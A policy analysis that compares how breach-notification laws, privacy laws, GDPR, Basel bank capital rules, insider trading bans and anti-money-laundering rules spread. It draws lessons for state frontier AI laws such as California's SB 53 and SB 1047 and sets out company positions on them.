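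Whether AI bans could spread as the Montreal Protocol did depends heavily on substitutes. An image generator can work well without producing sexual images of real people, so banning that use costs its maker little. A model that finds flaws in software is harder to replace, because defenders and attackers want the same skill. Chemical makers could switch to safer coolants, but a developer that withholds such a model has nothing equivalent to sell in its place.

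Trade measures for AI would also need a different target. Customs officers can stop a cylinder of gas, but a model's parameters cross borders as a file, and customers can use the model without importing anything. The chips used to train and run models are physical goods made by few companies, so a treaty would more plausibly restrict the supply of chips to non-members.

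## What spread in privacy law?

American states adopted laws requiring notice of data breaches about twice as fast as they adopted general privacy laws. Few have copied Illinois's right to sue over fingerprints and face scans. Abroad, however, 172 countries have laws that limit what organisations may do with personal data. Among national laws, these are the strongest counterexample to the idea that only mild rules spread.

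### Breach notification, from one state to fifty

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. It is a transparency rule, since the organisation still decides how to protect the data. California enacted the first one in September 2002, and it took effect the following July. Every later state law used it as a basic template, according to Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*

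No other state had a breach law until 2005, when ten adopted one, according to Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020). Sixteen more followed in 2006 and nine in 2007. In each year from 2006 to 2009, between 36% and 44% of the remaining states adopted one. The last five took until 2018, with Alabama and South Dakota last. Fourteen months after each was signed, SB 53 had two followers and the breach law had none, so a slow start is a poor guide to how far a law will spread.

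The turning point was a breach at ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data. In February 2005 it told about 35,000 Californians, as California's law required, that criminals had obtained their records. Officials in other states demanded the same notice for their residents, and the number of people affected eventually reached about 163,000. Without California's law, other states might never have heard of the breach, so the wave of laws that followed may have depended on that law as well as on the shock of the breach. AI incident reports are less likely to have this effect, because SB 53 exempts them from public records requests and no one receives a letter that might lead people in other states to demand the same.

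State legislators copied data breach disclosure laws without knowing whether the laws worked. Forty-five states had one by the end of 2009, but Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, knew of no attempt before their own to measure the effect. They also found that states with more identity theft did not adopt the law any sooner. A better explanation is that legislators emulated other states or learned from them what was politically safe.

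Low compliance costs probably helped too. The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives, so a retailer in Oregon already had to notify its Californian customers. For a national company, each further state law added fairly little cost. A breach could still be expensive, and the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million after one it disclosed in 2007. But most companies do not expect a breach, so they had less reason to fight the law than if they all had to pay every year.

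Abroad, breach notification has often spread as part of a broader data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, takes much the same approach as the American laws but lets regulators impose heavy fines. It also gives organisations 72 hours to inform the regulator, while American states that set a deadline often allowed 45 days or more, according to Bradshaw in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. CNIL, France's data protection authority, notes in *The European model* that Thailand's data protection law includes a notification duty like the GDPR's. In such cases, a transparency rule spread because legislators adopted a substantive law that contained it.

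### Did the notices reduce identity theft?

Early evidence suggested that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft. Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009. They compared changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes in states that had not. They estimated a reduction of 6.1% in the published version and 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) in a working version.

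The effect may not have lasted. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, also found less identity theft up to 2010, but no significant change over 2005 to 2019 as a whole. Bisogni and Asghari, using a different statistical method on data up to 2017, still found a slight reduction. By the time the last states adopted notification laws, large companies had been notifying customers in other states for years, so those last laws may have had little effect.

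Effects can also differ between provisions in ways that an average doesn't show. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) compared each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar complaint rates beforehand. Complaints fell by about 10% where companies also had to notify a state regulator, but by only 3–5% where the law required basic notice to consumers or gave individuals a right to sue. They rose by about 5% where companies had to report even breaches they considered low-risk, perhaps because people stop reading notices when they receive too many. These results suggest that a notification law's effect depends heavily on who receives the information.

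Legislators also hoped that companies would protect data better to avoid embarrassment. Murciano-Goroff compared the web server software of 213,810 companies based in California and elsewhere, before and after the 2002 law. Californian companies ended up with software 1.8–2.8% newer than they would otherwise have had. One estimate put the difference at about ten days. These figures probably understate the effect, because companies elsewhere with Californian customers had to comply too.

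Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number of breaches or stolen records after breach notification laws passed, whether or not the laws let victims sue. But breaches are hard to count because the laws also bring more of them to light. Bisogni and Asghari found about 28% more known breaches where a state's attorney general published the notices. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* reports that companies became more likely to increase their investment in cybersecurity after the laws passed, which is some evidence of better security.

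Fear of losing customers may be a weak incentive. In 2014 the home improvement chain Home Depot admitted that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with 114 that were farther away. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen more where they could easily shop elsewhere. They found no such difference, but their estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%. Their estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

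### Illinois's right to sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is much stricter than a notice law. Before a company collects someone's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of the face, hand or eye, it must explain the purpose in writing and get written consent. It may not sell the data. People can sue for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, and the state's supreme court held in 2019 that they need not prove harm beyond the violation itself. An employer that negligently scanned the fingerprints of 2,000 workers without consent could owe $2 million, even if each worker counted as only one violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over face recognition in photographs.

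Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but both left enforcement to the attorney general. Washington's 2023 health data law lets people sue over some uses of biometric data, though they have to show an injury to their business or property.

Other duties concerning biometric data have spread further. According to Hamilton (2025), eight states that were early to adopt breach notification laws later extended them to biometric data. Most of the general privacy laws states have passed since 2021 also require companies to get consent before using biometric data to identify someone. Many states have therefore accepted a duty similar to Illinois's, but without the fixed damages that made violations there so expensive.

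A private right to sue does not always stop a law from spreading. At least ten states let people sue under their breach notification laws, according to Vaaler and Greenwood's list. But victims of a breach often struggle to prove harm, since a thief could have got their details elsewhere. Fixed damages remove that difficulty, but they also make a company's costs depend on how many people sue, which neither the company nor the state can easily control. Illinois itself retreated somewhat in 2024, when legislators limited each person to one award instead of one for every scan.

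State enforcement can be costly too. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of face recognition. Companies may still prefer state enforcement because an attorney general brings few cases and can negotiate over how to comply.

### The California and Virginia models

California also passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, in June 2018. It gave people the right to see and delete the data companies held about them, and to stop companies from selling it. Legislators acted under pressure from Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had gathered enough signatures to put his own version to a public vote. He withdrew his proposal when they passed the law. In 2020 voters approved a second Mactaggart proposal, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. Many states have no procedure for citizens to put a proposed law to a public vote.

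Virginia's 2021 law gave other legislatures a different text to copy.

| Provision | California, as amended | Virginia, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Right to see, correct and delete data | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive data, such as health and biometric data | People can limit its use | Company needs consent first |
| Data about employees | Covered | Excluded |
| Enforcement | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general |
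| Regulator can write detailed rules | Yes | No |
| Private lawsuits | After some data breaches | No |
| Guaranteed chance to fix a violation first | No | 30 days |

Virginia's law is easier on companies in most respects, but its consent requirement is stricter than California's rule. Nearly all states that passed laws later started from Virginia's structure. Utah and Iowa weakened it, while Colorado let its attorney general write rules and Maryland banned the sale of sensitive data. Other states mostly left out California's separate agency, its coverage of employees and its right to sue after a breach.

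Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted Virginia's privacy bill. Industry drafting would help explain why the law doesn't let individuals sue, though not why it requires consent for sensitive data. Much less is publicly known about who drafted the later laws.

Disputes in other states suggest that lawsuits were the main obstacle. Washington's legislature repeatedly failed to pass a similar bill, largely because its members disagreed about enforcement. Vermont's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, objecting to its private right to sue. Vermont passed a privacy law in 2026, as did Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma. All four laws largely follow what Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) calls the consensus framework.

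These four brought the total to 24 states, according to Byte Back (2026). Most legislatures had finished their sessions by the summer, so the figure has probably not changed since. Counts differ slightly because some leave out laws that cover few companies. JD Supra's *Data Privacy in 2026* (2026) listed 19 states at the start of the year, while others listed 20. The four newest laws take effect in 2027 and 2028.

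The table compares the spread of breach notification laws and privacy laws. The breach notification figures use Bisogni and Asghari's dates, which mostly mark when a law took effect, while the privacy figures use the year of enactment. Counting privacy laws only once they took effect would widen the gap.

| Years after the first law | States with breach notification | States with a comprehensive privacy law |
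|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2003) | 1 (2018) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 36 | 5 |
| 5 | 41 | 13 |
| 6 | 45 | 20 |
| 7 | 45 | 20 |
| 8 | 46 (2011) | 24 (2026) |
| 15 | 50 (2018) | – |

Comprehensive privacy laws impose substantive duties, such as deleting data on request, so here a transparency rule spread faster than a stricter one. Still, almost half the states have adopted a comprehensive law, including Texas, Tennessee and several other Republican-controlled states, whereas only Democratic states have passed frontier AI laws so far. A privacy law that companies could accept was evidently able to pass under either party.

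### Limits on data use in 172 countries

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to *172 countries with data privacy laws* (Greenleaf, 2025). That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year overall and 5.4 a year since 2020. IAPP's *Notes on the updated global privacy law and DPA directory* uses a different list and finds data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions.

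Most of the newer privacy laws draw on European ones. MLex's *The GDPR resonates globally, perhaps even more outside Europe than in it* reports that Greenleaf counted 42 countries that had passed privacy laws since 2017 and called almost all of those laws "strongly GDPR-influenced".

The GDPR is a substantive law because an organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, before it may use personal data. It may collect only what its purpose requires, and must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. Disclosing a use does not exempt an organisation from these limits. A shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel cannot sell that address to advertisers merely because its privacy notice said it might.

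The EU gives other countries a practical reason to adopt similar limits. European law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, so a company normally needs special contract terms or another safeguard, and must check whether local law undermines it. The European Commission can remove this burden for a whole country by deciding that the country's protection is adequate, which the EU's highest court has interpreted to mean "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. Argentina has an adequacy decision, so a Spanish company can send its staff records to a payroll firm there almost as easily as to one in France.

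Adequacy works a little like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, but it applies milder pressure because data can still flow under contracts. It also directly rewards only a few countries. *Global data privacy 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025) reports that in January 2024 the Commission confirmed 11 older decisions, for places including Argentina, Canada, Israel and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Britain have decisions too. Data already move freely within the European Economic Area, but about 140 of the 172 countries are outside it, and most of those have no decision.

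Some of these countries may have hoped to get an adequacy decision. Others probably copied the EU for different reasons. China's 2021 privacy law, for example, has a data transfer clause that CNIL considers very similar to the adequacy rule, although China has no adequacy decision. Schwartz (2019) argues in *Global Data Privacy* that the EU's influence came not only from its market but also from a law that was easy to transplant and ideas that appealed to other governments.

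Large trading partners can sometimes get access to European data without copying EU law. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, but it negotiated an arrangement that lets American companies receive the data if they promise to follow certain principles. The EU's highest court struck down the first two versions, in 2015 and 2020, and the European Commission approved a third in 2023.

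These laws have spread widely, but reaching the count of 172 took 52 years, and that count includes laws with little enforcement. Ecuador and Indonesia, for instance, passed their statutes some time before setting up agencies to enforce them. A government that adopts strict duties but postpones enforcement, as South Korea did with its AI law, avoids much of the cost at first.

### Cost, lawsuits and market access

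Compliance cost is a plausible reason why American states adopted breach notification faster than comprehensive privacy laws. The ChoicePoint scandal is a rival explanation, but comprehensive privacy laws spread slowly even after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In March 2018, the public learned that the political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. California passed its privacy law three months later, but no other state passed a comprehensive one until 2021. High compliance costs clearly do not always stop a law from spreading, though, because American companies spent billions of dollars preparing for the GDPR and dozens of countries still copied it.

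The evidence about private lawsuits is clearer. Many states required consent for biometric data but left out Illinois's right to sue. States were much more willing to allow suits in which people had to prove harm. This reluctance to allow broader private lawsuits may help explain why all three frontier AI laws leave penalties to the attorney general. It also suggests that a state could pass a strict AI rule more easily without private enforcement, though the rule would then depend on an official willing to enforce it.

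Market access may explain why strict privacy laws spread better between countries than between American states. Alabama's companies could receive data from California before Alabama had a privacy law, so passing one gave them no new access. A country whose law satisfies the EU makes business easier for its exporters. The effect of market access is hard to separate from emulation, because the same European law offered both an incentive and a respected model. Researchers could test for it by checking whether countries that sell more data services to Europe adopted stricter laws, or adopted them sooner.

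The EU's AI Act has no close equivalent to the GDPR's adequacy decisions. A Vietnamese company that sells a high-risk system in Europe must meet the Act's requirements whether or not Vietnam has a similar law. If market access was the main reason the GDPR spread, fewer countries should copy the AI Act's risk controls than copied the GDPR.

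## What spread in financial regulation?

Strict financial rules have often spread as widely as disclosure rules, and sometimes faster. The first international standard on bank capital, which limits how much banks may lend, dates from 1988 and reached more than 100 countries within about six years. Climate reporting standards only require companies to publish information, yet several large economies are now weakening or delaying them. The strict rules spread mainly where countries that did not adopt them lost investors, loans or access to foreign banks. But many governments adopted only the easier parts, or passed laws they did not enforce.

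### Accounts that foreign investors can read

An accounting standard is a transparency rule, since it governs how a company reports its profits and debts but not how it runs its business. It can still change what investors see. The German carmaker Daimler-Benz reported a profit of DM615 million for 1993 under German rules, but a loss of DM1.8 billion when it restated its accounts under American rules, as it had to before listing its shares in New York. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) describes how other European companies voluntarily adopted American or international standards to attract foreign investors. Converting the accounts is a one-off expense, and afterwards a company has little reason to switch back.

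Most governments have chosen international accounting standards over American ones, although Simmons thought that smaller financial centres would generally follow the United States, the dominant centre. The EU has required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) since 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Accounting Standards Advisory Forum*. The United States keeps its own rules for domestic companies but has accepted IFRS accounts from foreign ones since 2007. A disclosure standard can evidently spread even when the largest market does not require it, at least if that market does not penalise companies for using it.

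Adoption also saves governments money, because they no longer have to maintain separate national standards, as the IFRS Foundation points out in its annual report. The gains for companies are less certain. A presentation by the IFRS Foundation (2026) lists more foreign analysts, more investment from abroad and cheaper capital, but the foundation is promoting its own standards. It reports more modest gains in Switzerland, where many smaller listed companies use a national standard. Among companies worth 4 to 6 billion francs, those using IFRS were followed by slightly more analysts than those using the national standard (6.3 against 5.5). Below 4 billion there was little difference. Market pressure to adopt a disclosure standard probably weakens as companies get smaller.

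### Rules that let companies explain themselves

Corporate governance codes are milder still. Britain's Cadbury committee introduced the usual model, "comply or explain", in 1992. A code might recommend that the chair of the board should not also be the chief executive, but a company may combine the two jobs if it tells shareholders why.

*When No Law is Better Than a Good Law* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2009) cites a newspaper report that Europe had 39 corporate governance codes by 2002 and that most companies did not comply with them. Some countries had more than one code, so fewer than 39 countries had adopted one. Companies may depart from a code if they explain why, but the low compliance suggests that codes spread more easily than the practices they recommend.

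### Climate reporting spreads and weakens

In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), set up by an international body of financial regulators, published voluntary recommendations on how companies should report climate risks. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), founded in 2021, drew on these recommendations for one of its first two standards, which it issued in June 2023. The standard, which binds companies only where a government adopts it, requires them to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, their exposure to climate risks and how they would fare under different climate scenarios.

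By 22 July 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB standards and 11 more planned to, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). Using the standards is voluntary in some of the 35. ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* reports a combined total of just over 20 in May 2024 and 36 in June 2025, so the total has grown by roughly one jurisdiction a month to reach 46.

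Despite that steady growth, there have been several retreats. Brazil, an early adopter, made reporting mandatory from January 2026 but in June switched to comply or explain. It still counts as an adopter on S&P Global's definition, which includes voluntary use. The EU, which has its own standards, greatly reduced the number of companies that must report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind them. A court has suspended one of California's two climate disclosure laws. New Zealand has required climate reports since 2023, but under current proposals the ISSB-based version would not become mandatory until 2033.

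Regulators in Brazil, the EU and the United States all mentioned the burden on companies, so cost can stall a transparency rule too. Much of that cost comes from gathering the information. From 2027 California will require large companies to report their "Scope 3" emissions, which include those of their suppliers and customers. A manufacturer may need data from hundreds of other firms, whereas an AI developer that publishes a safety framework mostly describes its own work. But cost is not the only explanation. The SEC stopped defending its rules in court after its leadership changed in 2025, and now argues that they also exceeded its legal authority.

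South Korea has moved in the opposite direction. In July 2026 its government cut the asset threshold for companies that must start reporting in 2028 from 30 trillion won to 10 trillion. It argued that conflict in the Middle East and its effect on energy prices had made climate and energy risks more important to manage. Governments can evidently disagree about whether this kind of disclosure is an unnecessary expense or a protection for the economy.

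### A limit on bank lending

Bank capital rules are substantive. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that can absorb a bank's losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, agreed the first international standard, Basel I, in 1988. Its central requirement fits on one line:

capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

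Suppose a bank has €100 million in company loans, €100 million in home mortgages and €100 million in its own government's bonds. Basel I typically weighted these at 100%, 50% and 0%, so the risk-weighted assets are 100 + 50 + 0 = €150 million. The bank needs capital of at least 8% of that, or €12 million. If it holds exactly €12 million and loses €3 million on its company loans, it has €9 million left against €147 million in weighted assets, a ratio of 6.1%. It must then raise about €2.8 million in capital or reduce its lending. Under a pure disclosure rule, it could publish the 6.1% ratio without doing either.

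The standard began as an agreement between the US and British central banks. Simmons reports that Japan, Germany and France accepted it partly because they feared that their banks would otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. Countries with no seat on the committee had a similar worry. Australia's central bank governor said that once the big centres had acted, others had to follow because "otherwise their banks risk being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". A bank cannot easily inspect the books of a foreign bank it lends to, so compliance with a recognised capital rule is useful evidence that the borrower is sound.

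In a 1994 survey, all 129 responding countries had capital requirements, and 92% of them (about 119) reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Simmons acknowledges that regulators may have exaggerated, but *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) gives a similar figure of more than 120 countries by 2005. If both numbers are roughly right, most of the spread happened within six years of the Basel accord.

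Compliance could be very expensive. After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, Indonesia expected to spend nearly 15% of its annual economic output on bringing its banks up to the 8% capital standard, although part of this repaid the central bank for emergency support and the government hoped to recover much of the rest. Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand all set Basel-style targets while borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Simmons thinks market pressure mattered far more than political pressure in spreading the standard overall, but the two are hard to separate in these three cases because a government that needs a loan has to satisfy its lender and reassure investors at once.

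### Selective copies of the later versions

Basel II, issued in 2004, let banks use their own models to estimate risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, Basel III added rules that limited banks' borrowing and required them to hold cash or assets they could sell quickly. Jones and Zeitz tracked the adoption of both in 100 jurisdictions outside the Basel Committee. By 2015, 71 had adopted some part of Basel II, but the average jurisdiction had adopted only 3.5 of its 10 components. For Basel III, 41 had adopted some part, and the average was 1.3 of 8 components. These averages may be too high, because regulators that had adopted some of the standards were probably more likely to answer the survey behind the figures.

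Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018), in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions*, surveyed 100 non-members three years later.

| Requirement | Latest version, at least in part | Older or domestic version | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Liquid assets to survive a short crisis | 54 | 27 | 19 |
| Limit on exposure to one borrower | 14 | 77 | 9 |
| Capital in proportion to total exposures (leverage ratio) | 16 | 4 | 80 |

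Thirty of the 40 jurisdictions with an older capital rule still used Basel I. Almost all of the 100 jurisdictions had also adapted the capital rules to their own banks, for instance by exempting those that do little trading. Some of these changes made the rules stricter.

Jones and Zeitz mainly blame complexity. Basel II relies on credit rating agencies and skilled supervisors, which many poorer countries lack. Their statistical tests also link adoption to deeper financial markets and, less consistently, to banks with international business, though the sample is small. Complexity cannot explain low adoption of the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and is one of the simplest parts of Basel III. Perhaps regulators saw little to gain from it because their banks could already claim to meet a Basel capital standard.

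Basel II also lets us compare the two kinds of rule within one package, because it contains both capital requirements and a "third pillar" that requires banks to publish information about their risks and capital. Jones and Zeitz found that 66 jurisdictions had adopted at least one of the capital components, while their breakdown implies that fewer than 60 had adopted the disclosure pillar. Of the 14 jurisdictions that adopted only one pillar, 12 chose capital. The comparison slightly favours capital, because adopting any one of its eight components counted and most regulators were updating capital rules they already had. Still, the disclosure requirement did not spread further than the capital requirements.

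Even the Basel Committee's own members have hesitated over the final parts of Basel III, which they were due to apply in January 2022. MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026) reports that about 75% of them had applied those parts or were about to by March 2026. The United States and Britain, which started the process in the 1980s, are among the slowest. When the dominant financial centre delays, competition gives others a reason to wait too. Britain postponed its rules to January 2027 to wait until American plans were clearer, as JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* explains. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026 after complaints that the existing American rules were stricter than the international standard, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026).

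### Insider trading bans that nobody enforced

A ban on insider trading forbids people with confidential information about a company from using it to trade the company's shares. The United States was the first country to enact such a ban and the first to enforce it. Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, checked for such bans in all 103 countries that had stock markets.

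| | Before 1990 | By the end of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with an insider trading law | 34 | 87 |
| Countries that had prosecuted anyone under it | 9 | 38 |

The number of countries with a law against insider trading more than doubled within a decade, which is fast for a ban. International bodies such as the World Bank and the IMF had encouraged their members to adopt securities laws, and influential research suggested that investors charge more for capital when the law does not protect them. But fewer than half of the countries with a ban had ever enforced it. Pakistan, for example, had not enforced its ban by the end of 1998, even though the ban was clearer and more specific than the American rule, which does not contain the words "insider trading". Weak enforcement may have helped the laws to spread, because insiders have little reason to lobby against a ban if they do not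 expect prosecutions.

Enacting a ban had no measurable effect by itself on the cost of equity, the return that investors demand for buying shares. The cost of equity fell significantly only after the first prosecution, as one would expect if investors care whether a ban works and not merely whether it exists. However, countries may start prosecuting when their courts and institutions are improving anyway, and that improvement could also make investors more confident.

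In their 2009 paper, Bhattacharya and Daouk tried to allow for this by modelling laws, prosecutions and the cost of equity together, using stock market data from 55 countries up to 1998. They still found that enforcement lowered the cost of equity, and that in emerging markets an unenforced ban raised it. Their explanation is that some insiders obey a law even when nobody enforces it. Those who keep trading then face less competition and earn more from each trade, so they have more reason to obtain precise information. Outside investors lose more to them and demand a higher return.

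The argument applies only to unenforced laws against acts that harm others but also protect the person who commits them. Insider trading, for example, partly protects a trader from better-informed rivals. Bhattacharya and Daouk do not expect unenforced pollution laws to backfire, because polluting does not protect a factory from other polluters.

Enforcement may not deliver every benefit either. *Insider trading laws and stock price informativeness* examines 48 countries between 1980 and 2003. After a country first enforced its insider trading law, share prices in developed markets reflected news about individual companies better, but those in emerging markets showed no significant improvement.

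### When a rule needs pressure

Unlike capital rules, American rules against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate income) gave many countries a reason to do the opposite. The stricter American banks became about large or suspicious deposits, the more other countries could earn by offering secrecy. Bankers in Liechtenstein told a financial magazine in 1996 that even a mild duty to report suspicious activity threatened their country's competitiveness.

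Simmons uses this contrast to predict when political pressure is needed for harmonisation, the convergence of different countries' rules. The prediction depends on whether other countries gain by copying the dominant financial centre, and whether the centre is harmed if they don't.

| | Other countries gain by copying | Other countries gain by differing |
|---|---|---|
| Differences harm the dominant centre | Bank capital: markets spread the rule, and international bodies offer technical help | Money laundering: the rule spreads under political pressure |
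| Differences do the centre little harm | Accounting: companies and stock exchanges spread the rule | Neither markets nor governments push, so little spreads |

The United States first tried to pressure other countries on its own. A 1988 law required the Treasury to negotiate with other countries to have their banks record cash deposits above $10,000, and it allowed the president to cut off uncooperative banks from the American payments system. The threat achieved little, partly because officials feared retaliation against American banks and did not want to encourage a rival payments system.

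In 1989 the leading economies set up the Financial Action Task Force. It recommended that governments make money laundering a crime, ban anonymous accounts and adopt laws for seizing criminal assets. Members review one another's laws, and the task force can publicly criticise members whose laws fall short. Turkey changed its laws substantially after such criticism. In 1996 the task force condemned a law in the Seychelles that offered immunity from prosecution to anyone who put more than $10 million into approved investments.

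In 2000 the task force began publishing a blacklist of uncooperative jurisdictions and advising financial institutions to be wary of them. The list initially named 15, including Russia, Israel, Panama and nine island states or territories. The political scientist J. C. Sharman, who studied how the rules reached developing countries, argued in 2008 that blacklisting was coercive even without formal sanctions. Foreign banks treat customers from a listed country as a higher risk, so ordinary businesses there can face delays or lose accounts. Other governments may then tighten their laws to avoid being listed. By October 2006 the task force had removed every jurisdiction from that first blacklist after they made reforms.

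Sharman also found that poorer countries adopted these rules despite high costs and little evidence that they reduced crime. Coercion was part of the explanation, but some governments copied the rules because respectable financial centres had them, and others competed to reassure foreign investors. The spread of the rules is therefore not evidence that they work.

The early history of these rules is also hard to reconcile with the idea that transparency rules spread first. According to Simmons, almost all industrial countries agreed by 2001 that money laundering should be a crime, but few had copied the American requirement to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Banks had lobbied hard against that requirement. The American banking industry estimated that the reporting system cost it up to $136 million a year. Banks that sell secrecy also lose business when they have to report on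 their customers, whereas a criminal ban puts most of the burden on launderers.

Simmons's framework suggests that limits on powerful AI models will need outside pressure if a country can attract developers by refusing to adopt such limits. Market pressure might be enough if customers or insurers avoided developers in countries without them, as banks avoid poorly capitalised counterparties. Neither kind of pressure would guarantee enforcement. Regulators can compare a bank's capital ratio with the 8% minimum, but they have no equally settled measure of whether an AI model is safe enough.

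## Why do companies and legislators accept disclosure where they resist controls?

Legislators have resisted AI controls less than the laws now in force suggest. California's and New York's legislatures both passed bills that barred dangerous releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's and Governor Hochul negotiated the ban out of New York's. Companies and governors accept disclosure partly because it costs little, but the record better fits another explanation, which is that a disclosure law still lets the company decide whether its model is safe enough to release.

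### Promises that companies had already made

In May 2024 leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to test their models for severe risks and publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories. By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had such frameworks, as Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter about SB 1047. Other companies had none, or had described theirs only vaguely.

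The publication duties in SB 53 came largely from these promises. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, describes the duties as codifying what developers had agreed to voluntarily. Developers can put the required report on a new model in a system card, a technical document that many already published at release.

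The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer did at the time (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Legislators later changed this to a confidential summary for the state. The change fits the low-cost explanation well, since they softened the publication duty that departed most from existing practice.

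But the companies had also promised controls, pledging at Seoul to withhold models whose risks were unacceptable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only vetted organisations access to Mythos, a model that can find thousands of software flaws. CSIS considers this consistent with the pledge. Turning the pledge into law would have required little more of a company that already meant to keep it.

Senator Scott Wiener had made a similar argument for the stricter bill, SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), he described it as asking companies to carry out safety evaluations they had already promised. In its letter, Anthropic called the burden of the amended bill feasible for companies like itself, but OpenAI opposed the bill.

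The low added cost of publishing explains why companies accepted it, but not why legislators wrote the promise to publish into law and left out the promise to withhold dangerous models. A voluntary pledge lets the company decide which risks are unacceptable, while under SB 1047 a court could have disagreed with the company's decision.

### One document or ten licences

Cost may still matter more as a rule spreads, because a company can reuse some kinds of compliance work. Suppose ten jurisdictions regulate the same model. The figures below are hypothetical.

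| Rule | Cost in the first jurisdiction | Cost in each further one | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | $2 million | $0.1 million | $2.9 million |
| Separate licence | $2 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Safeguard built into the model | $20 million | $0.1 million | $20.9 million |

When several jurisdictions require disclosure, a company writes its framework once and then pays only for small changes and filing. Each licence, however, needs a new application and new tests, and the regulator may refuse it. If ten regulators decide independently and each has a 90% chance of approving the model, the chance that all ten approve is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

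The safeguard is a substantive requirement and at first costs ten times as much as the framework. But once the company has built it, the tenth jurisdiction adds only $0.1 million, the same as for the framework. If companies fight a new law according to how much it adds to their costs, they should resist the first safeguard mandate hard and later copies very little. Any rule that a company can satisfy once for all jurisdictions therefore has this advantage, whether or not it requires disclosure.

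In the example, all ten jurisdictions accept the same safeguard. If one requires a filter that another considers inadequate, the company may have to build several filters. Disclosure rules can differ too, for instance in deadlines and definitions. And governments could make licences cheaper by recognising one another's approvals.

Companies care about reusing their compliance work. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The EU code contains risk mitigation as well as disclosure, so OpenAI was willing to have somewhat substantive commitments count toward compliance, at least ones it had chosen to sign.

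### What companies said about each bill

The table summarises public positions on three of the main state bills. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought another route to compliance, then welcomed the law | Endorsed |
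| Google | Objected | No public opposition | No comment when the House passed it |
| Meta | Objected | Called the law "a positive step" | No comment when the House passed it |
| Trade groups | US Chamber of Commerce urged a veto | CCIA and Chamber of Progress urged a veto | NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed |

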